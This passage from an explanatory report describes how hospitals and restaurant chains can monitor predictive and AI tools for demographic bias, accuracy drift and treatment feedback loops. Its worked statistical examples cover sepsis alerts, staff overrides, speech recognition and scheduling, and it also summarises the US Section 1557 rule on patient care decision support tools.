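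A model or score can have a good AUROC and still have such problems. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes a heart failure model that met the usual AUROC standard but was wrong about most of the patients it flagged as high-risk. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* examined a score for organ failure in intensive care. The AUROC was 0.77 for both men and women, but women generally died more often than men with the same score.

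*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* compared scores from MUST-Plus, the malnutrition software at Mount Sinai, with dietitians' assessments. Calibration differed between Black and White patients, and the software overestimated malnutrition in women compared with men. Recalibrating the scores, which means adjusting them to match observed rates, greatly reduced these differences without building a new model.

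Hospitals should include patients of unknown race when they audit for bias. In the organ failure study, these patients made up 14.3% of the total, and 14.1% of them died in intensive care, nearly double the overall rate. The score underestimated their risk. Some may have been too ill to answer questions on arrival, so an audit that excludes patients of unknown race could miss many of the sickest patients.

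### Whether staff respond differently by group

Few studies compare overrides by patient group. One of the largest, *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2.8 million primary care alerts at a New York health system. The 512 clinicians acted on about 15% of them. Clinicians seemed about 2% less likely to act on an alert for a Black patient than for a White one, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which alert appeared and who saw it.

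The kinds of alert patients received differed much more. After the researchers adjusted for visit type and general health, the likelihood of a medication alert relative to a preventive care alert was 55% lower for Black patients than for White patients. They did not adjust for which drugs patients took, so some of this gap may reflect different prescriptions.

Clinicians were also about 6% less likely to act on alerts for women. *Medication risk management and health equity in New Zealand general practice* reports a gap in the same direction. Women in that study received nearly twice as many alerts as men, however, so alert fatigue could explain part of the gap. Its results for Māori and Pasifika patients were too uncertain to show whether clinicians treated them differently.

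Viswanadham and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the difference in responses came from the type of alert, but some of those results are unusable, including an odds ratio with 29 digits. The researchers also did not judge whether the alerts were right, which is a more basic limit. Groups can have equal response rates but different error rates, so a hospital needs to review samples from each group to measure that group's catch rate and false override rate.

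Monitoring also needs to compare patients who are equally ill. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, doctors in an emergency department overrode 57% of alerts for the most severe patients and 69% for the least severe. Suppose 80% of one group's alerts were for the most severe patients and 20% for the least severe, and another group had the reverse. At those rates, doctors would override about 59% of alerts in the first group and 67% in the second, even if they ignored race and sex.

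### Why one month's data cannot show a gap

Suppose a hospital records 450 sepsis cases in one group and 50 in another over a year. The alert detects 80% of the first group's cases and 60% of the second's, a gap of 20 points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 450 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.072, or about 7 points

The 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the true gap is probably between 6 and 34 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so even a million cases in the larger group would leave the standard error at about 7 points.

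The smaller group would have only about four cases in a month, so the standard error of its detection rate would be about 25 percentage points. With four cases, that rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Even if the true rate were 60%, the alert would detect all four cases in about one of every eight months, and a manager might conclude that it worked better for the smaller group.

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia encountered this problem in early 2026, as described in *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). For 90 days, software that predicts cardiac arrest and other emergencies in children's intensive care made predictions from live records without showing them to staff. It detected 83% of the emergencies among White patients and 57% among Black patients. The *P* value was 0.07, meaning that if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this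 large about 7% of the time. The researchers reported that the software "exhibited fairness" but acknowledged that small numbers had limited the test.

The published ranges are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about zero to 52 points. That range is too wide to show bias and far too wide to rule it out. The effective sample was also smaller than 99 emergencies, because they were not independent and came from just 62 patients, 15 of them Black. A clearer report would give the gap with its range and leave the question of bias open until more data arrived.

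### Pooling, control charts and preset thresholds

The simplest remedy is to combine several months of data. In the sepsis example, six months would give a hospital roughly an even chance of finding a real 20-point gap at the usual 5% level, and a year would give it about an 80% chance. During that year, 20 patients in the smaller group would go undetected. A reviewer can read their charts as they come in and look for a common cause, such as slower blood tests. Epic's newer sepsis software gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so if one group waits longer for blood tests, its patients will go without a score more often. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the software had a usable score.

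Hospitals can also pool their data, but they should first compare groups within each hospital. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the alert threshold that detected 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If both used a threshold of 29, the alert would detect more than 60% of cases at Emory and less than 60% at Michigan. Black patients accounted for 66% of encounters at Emory and 15% at Michigan, so the combined data would show better detection for Black patients even if detection did not differ by race at either site.

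A control chart helps to spot changes over time by plotting a measure each month around its usual value, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross, often three standard errors away. For a group with 38 cases a month and a usual detection rate of 80%, the lower limit is about 60%. For a group with four cases a month and the same rate, the limit is 20%, so only a month in which the alert missed all four would cross it. If detection in the smaller group fell to 60%, the alert would miss all four cases about once every three years.

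A running total of unexpected misses works better for a small group. At a detection rate of 80%, the hospital expects to miss one case in five. It adds 0.8 to the total for each missed case and subtracts 0.2 for each detected one, so the total stays near zero on average. If detection falls to 60%, the total rises by about 0.2 per case. A hospital that investigates when the total reaches 5 would typically do so after about 25 cases, or six months. A lower limit would reveal the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

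The hospital should set its limits before it starts monitoring. Comparing ten groups every month for a year makes 120 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about six will look significant by chance. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for a stop. For the sepsis alert, a hospital might investigate any gap above 10 points over 12 months. If the whole 95% range is above zero, it might also have nurses screen all patients by hand until it finds the cause.

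Monitoring bias takes people as well as formulas. According to IHI, no ready-made tools yet track accuracy continuously, break it down by patient group and detect deterioration as it happens. Most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. IHI advises them to at least set a schedule, specify the measures teams must report and define thresholds for reconsidering a tool.

### How accuracy drifts

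Drift is a change in a system's inputs or accuracy after it is put into use. Patients may change. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that when patients changed early in the COVID-19 pandemic, sepsis alert patterns shifted and one hospital temporarily turned off its alerts. The definition of the outcome can also change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that sepsis models trained on an older definition performed erratically against the one that international guidelines adopted in 2016.

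Drift is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research that found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, but warns that this figure is not an estimate for pathology software.

Whether a hospital notices that a model's predictions have drifted depends on which measure it monitors. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017, then ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. The model's average AUROC was slightly higher in the later years (0.875) than in training (0.860), but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from almost zero to 7.4. The model still ranked patients well by their likelihood of admission, but its predicted totals were too inaccurate for planning beds.

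Retraining every six months raised the average AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better. This result is encouraging for admission forecasts, because predicting that a patient will need a bed does little to change whether she needs one. It may not carry over to sepsis alerts, which are meant to change what happens to the patient.

### When successful treatment makes an alert look wrong

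*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes software that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Suppose the software gives 100 patients a 60% risk, and 60 of them would go into shock without early treatment. Doctors respond to the warning with fluids and drugs and prevent half the cases. The records show 30 cases among 100 patients, so the software's risk estimate appears to have been twice as high as it should have been.

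If the hospital retrains the software on these records without accounting for treatment, prevented cases will count as errors, and similar patients will score about 30%. That is below the alert threshold of 40%, so the warnings will stop. Doctors will treat the next patients later, and up to 60 in every 100 will again go into shock.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this process with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well treatment worked. With its detection rate held at 90%, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) after one retraining. A hospital that retrained such a model would therefore have more false alarms for the same number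 of detected deaths.

Tools can also interfere with each other. In the simulations, the model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers built it after introducing one for kidney injury. When both models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A likely reason is that treating kidney injury saves some patients, so early signs of kidney trouble look less dangerous in the records than they are. Real losses would depend on how clinicians respond, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

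Feedback can also confirm a wrong prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. The software gives stem-cell transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't receive the treatment, and they die. After retraining, the prediction falls to 0%. The same could happen to any group wrongly denied treatment because of a software prediction, and the prediction would appear correct in the records.

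Several remedies exist, though none suits every tool:

- **Record the response.** Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to log when staff use a model, so that later analysts can allow for its influence.
- **Test silently.** In Philadelphia, staff saw none of the software's predictions, so the predictions could not change treatment. Silent testing is harder once staff depend on an alert.
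- **Randomise by ward.** If some wards use the alert and others don't, the hospital can compare what happens to patients instead of relying on the alert's apparent accuracy.
- **Model the treatment.** Software can estimate a patient's risk with and without treatment, but this requires detailed data and strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

Analysts can't solve the problem by looking only at patients whose alerts staff overrode, because those patients were usually less ill to begin with. A hospital should also investigate the cause of a fall in accuracy before it retrains a model, as *High Time for Pathology AI* advises. If detection has fallen because a laboratory changed its units of measurement, the hospital should repair the data connection.

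### The US rule on patient care decision support tools

American hospitals have a legal duty to look for some kinds of bias. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A regulation under it, *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), applies this ban to patient care decision support tools. Hospitals must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

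The regulation covers more than AI. It includes paper flowcharts for triage, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. A malnutrition score that uses a patient's age would also be covered. Software for nurse rosters or kitchen stock would normally fall outside the regulation, because it doesn't support decisions about an individual patient's care.

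In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. Section 92.210 is not on the list, so hospitals still have to comply with it.

A hospital that looked only for tools using race as an input would have missed the spending algorithm, which harmed Black patients without using race. The regulation's general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but someone has to compare results by group to discover the problem. The duties to identify and reduce risk set no numerical limit on an acceptable difference between groups and don't mention how staff respond to recommendations, so a hospital that wants to monitor overrides by group has to write its own standard.

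### Accents and dialects at the drive-through

Speech recognition can make more mistakes with some accents and dialects. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Suppliers have since replaced those systems, and ordering from a short menu beside a noisy road is a different task, so a restaurant can't use these figures to judge how well its current system works.

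No chain or supplier appears to have published an audit of how well a working drive-through system performs across accents or dialects. The mystery-shopper studies compared restaurant chains, not groups of customers.

The order log would be a poor substitute because it omits customers who leave without ordering. Suppose the software mishears 20 of 100 customers with a particular accent. Ten correct the order, and the other ten drive away. The log would contain 90 completed orders, ten of them corrected, for an error rate of 11% instead of 20%. Remote agents like those at Presto can also hide the gap, because they correct mistakes before anyone in the restaurant sees them.

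Crews can also respond differently to customers with foreign accents. An employee who takes over from the software as soon as she hears an accent may prevent mistakes, but she may also interrupt customers the software understood. If she waits longer to help customers with accents than others, they have to repeat themselves more often.

A chain could pay people with different accents to place the same scripted orders at the same restaurants. With 200 orders per accent group, error rates of 5% and 15% would give a gap of 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. Each group should include many speakers, because with only one or two, the gap could mostly reflect their individual voices. For each order, the chain should record what the software first entered, whether an employee stepped in, and whether the bag contained the right food.

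### Who gets the hours

Scheduling software can distribute hours unfairly even if it never uses race or sex. Suppose it gives the busiest shifts to servers with the highest sales per hour. A server who mostly works on Tuesdays has few customers, so her sales stay low and the software keeps giving her Tuesdays. Parents who can't work late may start with the quiet shifts and never leave them. A restaurant chain could reduce this effect by comparing servers only with others who worked the same shifts.

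No published audit appears to compare the hours that a restaurant scheduling system in actual use gives to different groups. Research on managers suggests that overrides need checking too. *What Explains Racial/Ethnic Inequality in Job Quality in the Service Sector?* (Storer, Schneider and Harknett, 2020) found that non-white workers in retail and food service were more exposed to unstable schedules. Part of the gap came from working at different companies, and part was linked to having a manager of a different race. The study did not separate rosters drafted by software from those written by managers.

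A restaurant chain can separate bias in the software's drafts from bias in managers' changes by saving both the draft roster and the final one. Suppose workers in two groups each ask for 30 hours a week, and the software drafts 28 hours for each worker. After managers' changes, workers in one group have 28 hours and workers in the other have 25. The software drafted the same hours for both groups, so the chain should look at the managers' reasons, starting with absences and shift swaps that workers requested. It should make the same comparison for late cancellations and for weekend evenings, when tips are often highest. A single restaurant with 15 employees will usually have too few people in each group for a reliable answer. The chain should therefore combine several months of rosters from many branches, while comparing workers within the same branch.
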